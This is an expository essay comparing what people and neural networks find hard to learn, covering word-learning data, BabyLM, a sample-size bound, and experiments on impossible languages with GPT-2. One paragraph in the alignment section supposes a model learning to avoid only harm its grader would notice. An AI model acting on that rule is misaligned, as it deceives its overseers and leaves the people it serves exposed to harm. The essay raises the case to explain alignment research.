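# Where people and AI models differ in what they find hard to learn, and what this shows about the models' concepts

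## How learning difficulty can be compared between people and models

The tasks that are hard for people often differ from those that are hard for neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure uses examples to adjust the weights until the program's outputs are close to the desired ones. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained this way to predict text. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, described machines that easily solved college-level mathematics problems but failed to add seven ones, a kindergarten question.

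In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to play draughts or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but could hardly get one to see and move like a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection had worked on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract reasoning for only a small fraction of that time, so people no longer notice how hard seeing is.

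Moravec was mostly thinking of programs that engineers wrote by hand. With machines that learn from examples, we can also ask how much experience each learner needs, and what that shows about the concepts it forms. This matters to anyone who hopes to teach an AI system human values, because the system will face cases it was not trained on.

### What "hard" can mean

In everyday speech, "difficulty" covers two quantities. Learning difficulty is the number of examples or training steps a learner needs to reach a given accuracy on something new. Task difficulty is how often an already trained person or model gets a task wrong. Children learn the method of long multiplication from a few dozen worked examples, but adults who know it still make mistakes with ten-digit numbers. Reading, by contrast, takes years to learn but then takes almost no effort.

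A learner's difficulty profile is the order of a set of items from easiest to hardest for that learner. Two learners can have similar average scores but different profiles. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught made-up categories with names like "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to an 18-layer image-recognition network. Size, shape or surface pattern determined what belonged to each category. In one condition, the other features varied in distracting ways and only one training pair in six had a label. The children scored 56 percent on size categories, 79 percent on shape and 81 percent on pattern, while the network scored 100 percent on size, 60 percent on shape and 72 percent on pattern. Size was the hardest feature for the children and the easiest for the network, even though their average scores were close, at 72 percent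 for the children and 77 percent for the network.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well, so that one learner tends to generalise by shape and another by size. Every learner needs some bias to go beyond its examples, so the term is not a criticism. A representation is the internal pattern of activity by which a model or brain encodes an input, such as a number, an object or an action.

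Most published comparisons of people and models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions summarized by a single score, typically the percentage of right answers. This score measures task difficulty but not learning difficulty, because it leaves out how many examples the learner needed. Averaging also hides the profile of difficulty across questions. The score provides little evidence about inductive bias, which shows only on questions where two rules that both fit the training data give different answers. It also cannot identify the learner's representations, because many different encodings can produce the same answers.

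In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) directly measured how hard words are to learn, using checklists on which parents of 1,841 children marked what their child could say. In Frank's statistical model, every word has a difficulty and every child an ability, and the logarithm of the odds that the child says the word is ability minus difficulty. Ability grows as κ times the logarithm of age, so the odds grow as age to the power κ. If κ is 1, each hour of speech counts equally, and the odds of knowing a given word double when the child's age doubles. Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by more than a thousand. For example, toddlers may hear "book" thousands of times before they say it, but by preschool they may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

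The comparable exponent stayed near 1 for small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The children's learning probably accelerated partly because their memory and processing speed improved as they grew up, which has no counterpart in a network. Frank's evidence is also a statistical fit to parents' reports rather than an experiment. Still, the result is evidence that a word's difficulty depends on who is learning it and how much that learner already knows.

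### What each side learns from

Children learn to talk from very little language by the standards of machine learning. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, estimate that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age twelve. Frank's estimate for the early years is higher, at up to 30 or 40 million words by age three. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) gives a total by age 18 of about 32 million words at 600 words an hour for eight hours a day, and about 142 million at 1,800 words an hour for twelve hours a day. The estimates vary partly because researchers differ on whether to count speech that the child only overhears. A round figure of 100 million words by adolescence is good enough for comparison with models.

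That round figure is also the size standard of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Its larger corpus holds 100 million words. The smaller holds 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. The texts only approximate a child's diet. Of the original corpus, as Warstadt and colleagues describe it, 56 percent was transcribed or scripted speech, but film subtitles made up 31 percent and speech addressed to children only about 5 percent. The 2026 edition comes closer, with 28 million words of child-directed speech out of 100 million. (On the competition's own tests the best early entries outscored a model with trillions of words behind it.)

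Limiting the size of a corpus does not limit how many times a model can train on it. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) therefore cap total exposure, including repeats, at a billion words for the larger corpus and 100 million for the smaller. This allows about ten passes through each, because they judge hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. Entrants must also submit snapshots of the model taken during training, at first one for every million words, so that the organisers can measure how fast it learned as well as how good it became.

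Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large model, uses far more language than a child hears. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a run on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word, part of a word or a group of digits. Token counts depend partly on the tokenizer. Motif's can merge several words into one token, and other models' tokenizers would have turned the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, DeepSeek's larger model was trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a child hears by adolescence. Warstadt and colleagues described a gap of three or four orders of magnitude, which has since grown to more than five for models like these.

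Whether words are the right thing to count is disputed. A child's words come with sights, sounds, touch and the results of the child's actions, while most of what a model reads comes with none of these. Physiologists estimate that a human eye sends the brain some ten million bits a second, which adds up to 2 × 10¹⁵ bits over the roughly 200 million waking seconds of the first twelve years. The model's 33 trillion tokens, at about four bits each, come to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this count, the child has had about fifteen times as much data as the model.

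A speculative essay, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, argues that the count of sensory data is unconvincing because most of what reaches the eye is redundant, and because deaf and blind people, who receive much less of this data, often have normal fluid intelligence. It adds that training on robotics data has not so far improved models' other skills. Similarly, Choshen and colleagues report that no BabyLM entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. However, the evidence from deaf and blind people shows only that people can do without one of these senses. A blind child still handles objects, moves among them and learns what happens when they fall, and a text corpus provides none of this experience.

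Some people also count evolution as part of human training, as a run lasting hundreds of millions of years. This is partly right, but the genome limits what evolution could pass on. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to less than a gigabyte, and only part of that affects the brain. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on a large store of facts. The wiring, drives and ways of learning that it could have passed on are closer to inductive bias than to data.

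In a data-matched comparison, people and models learn from the same, or a similar, amount and kind of experience. Researchers have to decide when to start counting that experience. A seventeen-year-old may learn to drive in a few dozen hours, but only after seventeen years of watching things move, so a network that starts from random weights is a poor match. A pretrained model that gets a little extra experience is a closer one. That experience can come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, or from in-context learning, in which the examples are in the prompt and the weights don't change. For a child learning its first words, a small network trained from scratch on a BabyLM corpus is a better match.

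### From difficulty to bias, and back

Under idealised conditions, learning theory gives an exact link between inductive bias and learning difficulty. Suppose a learner has a list of possible rules and assigns each rule h a prior P(h), which measures how readily it would adopt h before seeing any data. The priors add up to at most 1. The learner sees m independent, correctly labelled examples and adopts the rule with the highest prior among those that fit every example.

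Now take a bad rule, one that would misjudge more than a fraction ε of new cases. The chance that it fits one random example is below 1 − ε. The chance that it fits m in a row is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). The learner wants to keep the total chance that any bad rule slips through below δ, and it can divide this allowance among the rules in proportion to their priors, so that h gets δP(h). A bad rule stays within its allowance once exp(−εm) ≤ δP(h). Solving for m gives

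$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

An m large enough for the true rule is also large enough for every rule with a higher prior. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever rule the learner adopts will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases.

With an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, a learner needs 10 × (6.93 + 3.00), or about 100 examples, to learn a rule with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand). For a rule with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), it needs 10 × (27.73 + 3.00), or about 307. Each halving of the prior adds about seven examples. A learner that gave shape rules a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ and size rules a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ would find shape easier to learn, and swapping the priors would make size easier.

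Inferring a learner's bias from observed difficulty is much less reliable than predicting difficulty from bias. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a learner may need fewer, for instance when a teacher chooses them well. In addition, a real network's biases come from its architecture, its training procedure and what it learned before, rather than from a list of rules with priors attached. A prior can at best summarize the combined effect of these factors.

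Inferring learners' representations from what they find difficult is even harder than comparing difficulty, because learners with different representations can find the same items hard. Imagine two learners who judge which of two numbers is larger. One encodes each number as a rough position on a line, so it struggles when the numbers are close together. The other encodes numbers as strings of digits and compares those of equal length from the left, so it struggles when many leading digits match. Both will find 3 against 9,000 easy and 8,412 against 8,413 hard, and on a test made of such pairs their difficulty profiles could be identical. Other pairs would reveal the difference. The first learner finds 7,999 against 8,000 harder than 8,012 against 8,912 because the numbers are closer together, while the second finds it easier because the first digits differ. A shared order of difficulty is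 therefore weak evidence of shared concepts unless the test items were chosen to distinguish between the possible encodings.

### When a failure is only a failure to show it

A learner may know something that a test fails to show. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have called the knowledge competence and the behaviour performance, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. Firestone illustrates it with infants. Babies drop their favourite toys because they have poor motor control, not because they know nothing about gravity, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

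Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the limits of both people and machines, and collects cases from machine vision in which doing so changed the conclusion. For example, tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network call a cat a dog. When researchers gave networks a human limit by putting a model of the human retina in front of them, the changes that still fooled the networks began to look doglike, and people who saw the pictures only briefly also said "dog".

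Researchers can also do the reverse and give people a machine's limit. Networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which nobody would say if asked to describe the patterns. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose among labels from that list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

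A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and models on different materials. People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph, but their accuracy drops abruptly below a critical crop size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but they had been tested on crops from experiments on people. When researchers selected crops for the network instead, its accuracy dropped as sharply as people's.

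Some differences remain even when the comparison is fair. Firestone gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which nine image networks stayed at or near chance after training. All of these networks date from the 2010s, so the results may not hold for current models, but the same procedure can be used to test them. A fair comparison also needs a realistic human baseline. People often make mistakes, so an ideal reasoner is a poor standard for judging models. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated conception of human competence.

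### Why alignment researchers care

Value alignment means that an AI system pursues what people want and accept. People teach it largely through examples of good and bad conduct, and examples always fit more than one rule. Suppose the intended rule is "avoid harm", but the examples also fit "avoid harm that the person grading the answers would notice". If a model's prior strongly favours the second rule, the model will learn that rule and keep it until it sees an example where the two rules give different answers. People can trust such teaching only as far as the concepts the model learns easily match the ones they had in mind.

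The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed an optimistic view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many different learners will settle on the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world makes them useful. An abstraction is a summary that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict things elsewhere. For example, a gear contains countless molecules, but its angle of rotation is enough to work out what it will do to the rest of the machine. A system could track every molecule instead, but this would take an enormous amount of computation or data. Wentworth therefore expects nearly all highly capable systems to use much the same summaries.

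Wentworth distinguishes the things people value, such as trees, other people and perhaps liberty, from human values themselves. Wentworth has put the chance that the things people value are natural abstractions at 85 percent or more, but is less certain that human values are. A model could have the same concept of liberty as people do but lack a compact concept of how much safety people would give up for it.

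Wentworth argues that even if models and people start from different priors, the data should swamp the difference for an extremely wide range of priors. The sample-size formula partly supports this. The number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of the prior, so lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a trillion adds about 207 examples, which is negligible for a learner with trillions of tokens. But the derivation assumes that training examples come from the same distribution as the later cases. If two rules agree on everything in the training data, more of that data won't separate them, and which rule the learner favors will depend on its prior. Text may lack the cases that distinguish some human concepts from very similar ones.

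Critics object that abstractions depend on the observer. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, will form no concept of blue. Goals matter too. Suppose two otherwise identical systems play on a grid of 36 squares that can be black or white. One earns points for black squares in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and the other for a white rim around a black centre. Under pressure to keep their programs short, the first will come to use the concept "top half" and the second "rim". If the hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, these critics say, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems think alike.

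Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis reply that if both systems share a board and must predict each other, each has reason to learn the other's concepts. They also point out that people who are both deaf and blind learn to use ordinary concepts through touch. And on Wentworth's account of the hypothesis, the world has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and weaker or narrower agents may use different parts of that set, so some disagreement is to be expected.

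The last reply is hard to test, because a defender can attribute any observed mismatch to different senses or goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, holds a more testable view. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects much larger differences wherever its concepts involve facts about itself, such as what counts as "easy to understand". On that view, people and models should agree well on physical objects and less well on concepts that depend on the mind that holds them, and human values look more like the second kind.

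### Four checks

Comparisons between people and models vary a great deal in quality, and four questions help to sort them.

1. Was the data matched? Amount, kind and repetition all count, and so does what each learner brought along. Qiu and Leong kept the conditions for their two learners close, but the network went over its material 200 times. For unlabelled pairs it also received a signal telling it whether the two objects belonged to the same category, where the children heard only "Look at these!" The children, for their part, had five years or more of looking at objects behind them. If a mismatch shrinks as the experience of the two sides grows more alike, the data explains at least part of it.

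2. Was the task format fair to both? A language model reads numbers as tokens that may hold one digit or several, so it can fail at a sum because of how the digits reached it. People tire, misread instructions and run out of working memory.

3. Did anyone compare difficulty item by item? Equal averages can hide opposite profiles, as they did for size and shape. The items should also include some on which rival explanations predict different orders, like 7,999 against 8,000.

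4. Did anyone examine the inside of the model? Researchers can look for a concept in the network's activity, or test which pairs of things each learner treats as similar. Better still, they can alter the activity and see whether behaviour changes in the way the supposed concept would predict. Where nobody has looked, a matching profile supports forecasts about more items of the same sort and not much else.

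## Artificial languages that no human community speaks

Human languages vary widely, but they all seem to avoid certain kinds of rule. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun is "cabinet". To choose the right verb form, a speaker has to treat "the keys to the cabinet" as one phrase, which linguists call a constituent, and find its main noun. Linguists know of no language in which a verb agrees with whatever word stands four places before it. Noam Chomsky attributes this to Universal Grammar, an inborn set of constraints that lets children learn rules about constituents but not rules about counted positions. Linguists in this tradition call languages that break the constraints impossible.

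Many of them also hold that language models have no comparable limits. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that such programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) quotes and defends the passage. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) calls the models useless for linguistics, partly for this reason. A learner that finds every language equally easy can't explain why human languages have the forms they do. Its fluent English would also be poor evidence that it shares people's inductive bias, because it would have become just as fluent in a language that no child could learn.

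Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) point out in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* that if impossible languages were harder for a model with no built-in grammar to learn, this would be evidence against the view that strong innate biases shape the world's languages.

The newspaper essay linked its claim to a single experiment. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) tested recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. Earlier work had shown that such networks are good at predicting whether a verb should be singular or plural. Mitchell and Bowers found that the networks also learned this agreement in sentence structures that no natural language has and that people struggle to process, such as partly reversed sentences. The weights that handled the natural and unnatural structures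 overlapped substantially, which Mitchell and Bowers took as a sign that the networks' knowledge was not human-like.

This experiment showed that the networks could learn the unnatural patterns. "Equal facility" could mean equal speed or equal final success, because a model can learn a language slowly and still end up predicting it well. Speed measures learning difficulty, while final success is closer to a measure of task difficulty.

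### Three families of impossible English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of languages on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. It is a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. For each artificial language, they rewrote the sentences of the larger BabyLM corpus by a rule and trained five models on the result, each starting from random weights and using a different random seed. Each run lasted 3,000 training steps, or ten to twelve passes through the text.

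The languages fall into three families. The shuffle languages reorder the tokens of each sentence. The most extreme one gives every sentence a new random order. Others give all sentences of the same length the same scrambled order, scramble tokens only within windows of three, five or ten, or put the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones. The reverse languages insert a marker at a random point and then reverse either the whole sentence or the part after the marker. The hop languages remove the ending from third-person present-tense verbs and put a singular or plural marker four tokens or four words later.

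Each family has a control that is as close to English as possible. The control for the reverse family has the random marker but no reversal, and the control for the hop family has the singular or plural marker directly after the verb. GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into three tokens, so one sentence comes out like this:

| Rule | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | He cleans his very messy bookshelf. |
| Shuffle in windows of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
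| Full reversal (random marker left out) | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |
| Verb marker four words later (written here as "s") | He clean his very messy bookshelf s. |

Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It comes from the surprisal of each token, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability:

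$$S(w_i) = -\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(w_i)}$$

A token with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of three bits. A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Clear differences appeared after about 500 training steps. Perplexity was highest for the fresh random order, followed by the fixed order per sentence length and then the windows of ten, five and three tokens. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity in this family throughout training. The controls for the reverse and hop languages also had the lowest perplexity in their families, but the reverse languages came much closer to their control, and the hop languages differed from theirs only minimally.

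Perplexity averages over every token, and few tokens in the hop languages are verb markers. Kallini and colleagues therefore tested the markers separately, on 10,000 test sentences. In one test, they measured the average surprisal of the marker where it belonged. In another, they removed the marker and compared its surprisal in that position with the surprisal of the token that followed. After "He clean", for example, a model that has learned the control language should assign "his" a much higher surprisal than the marker. The control model did best on both tests throughout training. The models trained on the counting languages also learned where the marker belonged, but less well, and counting words was harder for them than counting tokens. People don't read in tokens, so this last difference has no human counterpart.

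In a third experiment, the researchers examined the internal activity of the hop models. They gave a model the start of a sentence with a singular subject, up to the point where the marker should come, and then the same start with a plural subject. They copied the activity at one layer and one token position from the plural run into the singular run, and checked whether the model now gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one. If it did, that position at that layer carried the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. They repeated this for every layer and position to trace the path of that information through the model.

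In all three languages, the subject's number followed much the same path through the model. It was carried at the subject's position up to about the third of the twelve layers, then at the last token before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100 percent on this test after about 1,500 steps, earlier than the other two. The unnatural rule therefore slowed learning but did not produce an unnatural mechanism. Kallini and colleagues describe the mechanism as a natural, modular solution to an unnatural pattern. Mitchell and Bowers had similarly found shared machinery for natural and unnatural structures, but interpreted it as a sign of non-human knowledge. Which interpretation is better depends on how human brains handle such rules.

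### Whether the hard languages are only random or complicated

Bowers and Mitchell argue that Kallini and colleagues' results do not threaten Chomsky's position. They say only two of the artificial languages were really hard for the models. One shuffled the words of each sentence afresh, which left no structure to learn. The other used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, which amounts to a different random language for every length. They say the models learned several others almost as easily as English, and that this is enough to rule the models out as theories of human learning. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the original study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible variant was harder than English. Both sides are describing the same learning curves, but Futrell and Mahowald look at the ranking of the languages, while Bowers and Mitchell look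 at the size of the gaps between them.

Bowers and Mitchell are clearly right about the language that puts each sentence in a fresh random order. If the nine tokens of the bookshelf sentence make sense in only one order, a random shuffle replaces it with one of 9! = 362,880 possible orders. This adds 18.5 bits to the sentence, or about 2 bits per token. Even a perfect predictor would then have about four times its old perplexity, so the increase comes from the language and would affect any learner.

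The other shuffles are reversible, so a perfect predictor given the rule would do exactly as well on them as on English. Any gap must therefore come from the learner, but it could still reflect the complexity of the rule. A list of scrambled orders, one for each sentence length up to thirty tokens, takes nearly 1,400 bits to write down. The order also depends on the sentence's length, which a left-to-right model doesn't have when the sentence starts.

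Complexity is a weaker explanation for the window shuffles. Specifying one order for a window of ten tokens takes only 22 bits. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, that adds about 150 examples at an error of 0.1, and these models trained on 9.7 million sentences. The estimate is too low for GPT-2, because it assumes a learner that already has English as a hypothesis and only needs to find the shuffle, while GPT-2 starts with nothing and has to learn the scrambled patterns directly. Still, it suggests that the shuffles were hard less because the rule is long than because it moves related words apart.

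*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a related problem that the linguist Tim Hunter found in the hop languages. The marker is next to the verb in the control language but four tokens or words away in the counting languages, so the languages differ both in whether the rule counts and in how far the marker is from its verb. Natural languages have many dependencies between distant words, which people handle using constituents. A proper test would compare "put the marker four words after the verb" with a rule such as "put the marker after the object". Both rules give the same result in the bookshelf sentence, because its object, "his very messy bookshelf", is four words long, so the test would need sentences with longer or shorter objects.

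Hunter's objection shows that the surprisal test can't distinguish a bias against counting from a bias against distance. As Hunter acknowledges, it doesn't show that models lack a bias against counting. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) take up Hunter's proposed language pairs as candidates for future experiments.

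Leivada and colleagues raise a broader doubt about using probability to measure grammar. They gave eight trained models, with up to 32 billion weights, 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and several altered versions of each. The models assigned a lower probability to the senseless "cold laptops" than to the ungrammatical "water cold", and about the same probability to the merely strange "cold tears" as to "water cold". The probabilities evidently reflect meaning and plausibility as well as grammar. This is less of a problem for Kallini and colleagues, because their languages are made by rewriting the same sentences, so the meanings stay the same.

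### Other languages and smaller changes

The languages Kallini and colleagues made were all altered versions of English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the comparison in 12 languages from four families. They built a corpus of translated sentences, about 10 million words in the English version, so that models learned from the same content in every language. They also used GPT-2 small, with three seeds and 1,200 training steps.

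Within each language, the results mostly agreed with the earlier ones. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its impossible variants at every measured point. The exception was Italian, where a variant that swaps every two neighbouring tokens did slightly better than the real language, though not significantly (p = 0.353). The gaps were clearest early in training. They later shrank, and some were no longer significant, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese. The evidence that the models learned real languages faster is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ended up learning them better.

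The separation was worse between languages. The models for Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than the model for English shuffled in windows of three. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell real from impossible languages by their perplexities, and it scored 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't clearly count against the models, because perplexity also depends on how a tokenizer divides up a language, and Arabic may be harder to predict than English for reasons unrelated to whether a child could learn it. Comparing each language with its own variants is a better test of bias.

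Ziv and colleagues also made that comparison but got a different result. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of nine languages, and on six altered versions of each. The real language had the lower perplexity on average in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal did so in only two, as did exchanging the first and third tokens of each sentence. Reversed English was easier than the control throughout training, which directly contradicts Kallini and colleagues, who had used the same kind of model.

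Ziv and colleagues' score averages the gap between two curves over the whole of training. Perplexity starts very high and falls steeply, so the early measurements dominate the average, and the score mainly measures how fast a model learns. To measure final success, they compared the lowest perplexity each model reached. On both measures, the altered versions clustered around their parent language. Russian and Italian, for example, were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages.

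The conflict has several possible explanations. Ziv and colleagues used different training text and a different tokenizer, which splits text at spaces. They also skipped the gradual increase in learning rate with which Kallini and colleagues began training. Their reported computing time, about 81 hours at an hour per run, allows only one run per dataset, so chance differences between runs could have decided the closest comparisons. Exchanging two tokens per sentence is also such a small change that a near-tie is unsurprising. Still, Ziv and colleagues reasonably argue that a real bias should not vanish whenever someone changes the training settings. The evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion about which version of the reverse languages is harder for GPT-2 to learn, but all three studies found the same direction of effect for local shuffling.

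A tougher test changes less of the language. Some word orders are easy to imagine, and perhaps to learn, but are rare or absent among the world's languages. Yang and colleagues altered only noun phrases, in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. According to Joseph Greenberg's Universal 20, a generalisation from the 1960s, certain orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun never occur, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". If models shared the human preference, these orders should have been harder for them to learn than the ones that languages use.

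All five versions of the text with rearranged noun phrases had lower perplexity than the original in all four languages, whether or not any real language uses their order, although the difference was significant only in English. Yang and colleagues suspect that this is because every rearranged noun phrase followed one strict order, while real languages allow exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". More regular text is easier to predict. Even English rearranged to follow its own usual order without exception had slightly lower perplexity than real English.

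Yang and colleagues therefore added a test of generalisation. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in noun-phrase order and checked how often each model gave the higher probability to the order it had trained on. In all four languages, models trained on the two orders that no language uses scored lower than the model trained on the natural order, so they had learned their own order less reliably. This looks more human-like than the perplexity result, but it is a single test on four languages.

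Languages tend to be harmonic, which means that the main word of a phrase consistently comes first or consistently comes last. English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, while Japanese puts both after. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) changed these correlations across whole sentences. Models were often slower to learn versions that broke the patterns, but on some measures they ended up performing about as well. Xu and colleagues warn, in a passage that Bowers and Mitchell quote, that extra noise in the altered texts could explain some or all of the difference.

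### Why distance between related words matters

Kallini and colleagues suggest that some of these languages are harder because they lack information locality, the tendency of words that help to predict each other to stand close together. In "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", "messy" helps to predict "bookshelf" and comes right before it. Shuffling within windows of ten tokens can put the two words nine places apart, while shuffling within windows of three can put them at most five apart, even if they fall in neighbouring windows. Full reversal keeps all distances the same, which would explain why it did so little harm.

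Fading memory is an obvious source of people's preference for locality, because it makes a distant word less useful for predicting the next one. A transformer doesn't have this problem, because it has access to all earlier tokens in its input at once and has to learn from added position signals which ones are near. It is therefore unclear where its locality bias comes from, if it has one.

McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, designed languages to isolate the effect. They call a language k-antilocal if the k symbols before any position carry no information about the symbol there. Formally, if W is a symbol and Cₙ the n symbols before it, then

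$$I(W; C_n) = 0 \quad \text{for all } n \le k$$

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Their languages have an alphabet of six letters, a to f, and consist of three-letter groups. The first letter of each group is random, and the group's type determines how the other two follow from it. One type might always step forward by one letter, as in "bcd" and "efa", where the alphabet wraps around. Another might step forward by two, as in "ace", or by two and then five, as in "dfe". For k = 1, take a sequence of two one-step groups, "bcdefa", and a sequence of two two-step groups, "acefbd". The control sentence joins them end to end, giving "bcdefaacefbd". The antilocal sentence alternates between them, giving "baccdeeffbad", so neighbouring letters come from different sequences and a letter doesn't help predict the next one.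 The useful clue is always two places back, or k + 1 places back when there are k + 1 sequences.

Both sentences have the same letters and the same amount of randomness, since only one letter in three is free. The lowest possible loss (average surprisal in natural-log units) is therefore about the same for both, (ln 6)/3 or roughly 0.6 per letter. The design also keeps models from getting more practice with short dependencies, as they do in real text, where most dependencies are short.

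McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on languages with k from 1 to 8, each with 80,000 training sentences of about 1,000 tokens. In every language, the model's final loss came within 1 percent of the best possible. Distance therefore had no noticeable effect on final success, but it had a large effect on how fast the model learned. On the antilocal languages, GPT-2 did no better than random guessing for long stretches, which never happened on the controls, and it generally took longer to catch up as k grew.

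Kallini and colleagues stopped training after 3,000 steps, so a higher perplexity could mean that GPT-2 had reached its limit or that it needed more time. McInnerney and colleagues' models had time to finish learning, and the gap closed. But their languages were far simpler than English, each with six symbols and one length of dependency. A bias that only slows learning in such a language could prevent a model from ever fully learning a more complicated one from a limited corpus.

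The same researchers also trained DeBERTa, a masked model. It learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next token from what came before. DeBERTa learned each antilocal language about as quickly as its control. GPT-2's locality bias may therefore come from predicting text in order. People also hear speech in order, so part of the bias could have the same cause in people and GPT-2. But DeBERTa also handles position differently from GPT-2, and the experiment can't show which difference matters.

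Models' biases can also change with a little training. Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, report that 500 training steps on an artificial language with grammar-like tree structures made a model more resistant to learning reversed text than 500 steps on a more abstract one did. So even if today's models learn reversed English easily, transformers trained differently might not.

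### What people do with impossible rules

The debate rests on the assumption that people can't learn impossible languages, or at least find them much harder. Bolhuis and colleagues state that children cannot acquire linguistic patterns based on linear order. Nobody can test this directly, because it would mean raising a child with only an impossible language, which, as Kallini and Potts note, would be deeply unethical. Existing experiments gave small sets of rules to people who already had a native language.

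The best-known study of people learning invented rules is *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (2003), by Musso, Moro and colleagues. They taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the principles of Universal Grammar. Some of the unreal rules depended on counting words, for instance to decide where to put a negation. As the participants learned, activity in Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that is important for language, increased for the real rules of both languages but not for the unreal ones.

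The experiment's main reported result is this difference in brain activity. Futrell and Mahowald report that its participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. Chomsky and colleagues argued that language models are unlike people because they learn possible and impossible rules "with equal facility". If the adults in this experiment did so too, equal ease of learning can't show that a learner is non-human.

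Bolhuis and colleagues rest their case on the brain result, the only remaining evidence of a mismatch, which they cite as evidence that the human brain distinguishes real from impossible languages. But they judge people by brain activity and models by ease of learning. Adults and models differ little in how easily they learn this kind of rule. Their internal activity may differ, since Broca's area responded differently to the unreal rules, whereas Kallini and colleagues' models used the same mechanism for natural and counting rules.

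Even that contrast is uncertain. Activity in a whole brain region is a much coarser measure than the path of one piece of grammatical information through a network. The participants had also used German for decades before they encountered an unreal rule, so they may have processed it as a puzzle rather than as language. Kallini and colleagues trained their models on the counting rule from the first step, without ordinary English verb endings. A closer parallel would be a model that had already learned English and then had to learn a counting rule from a few examples.

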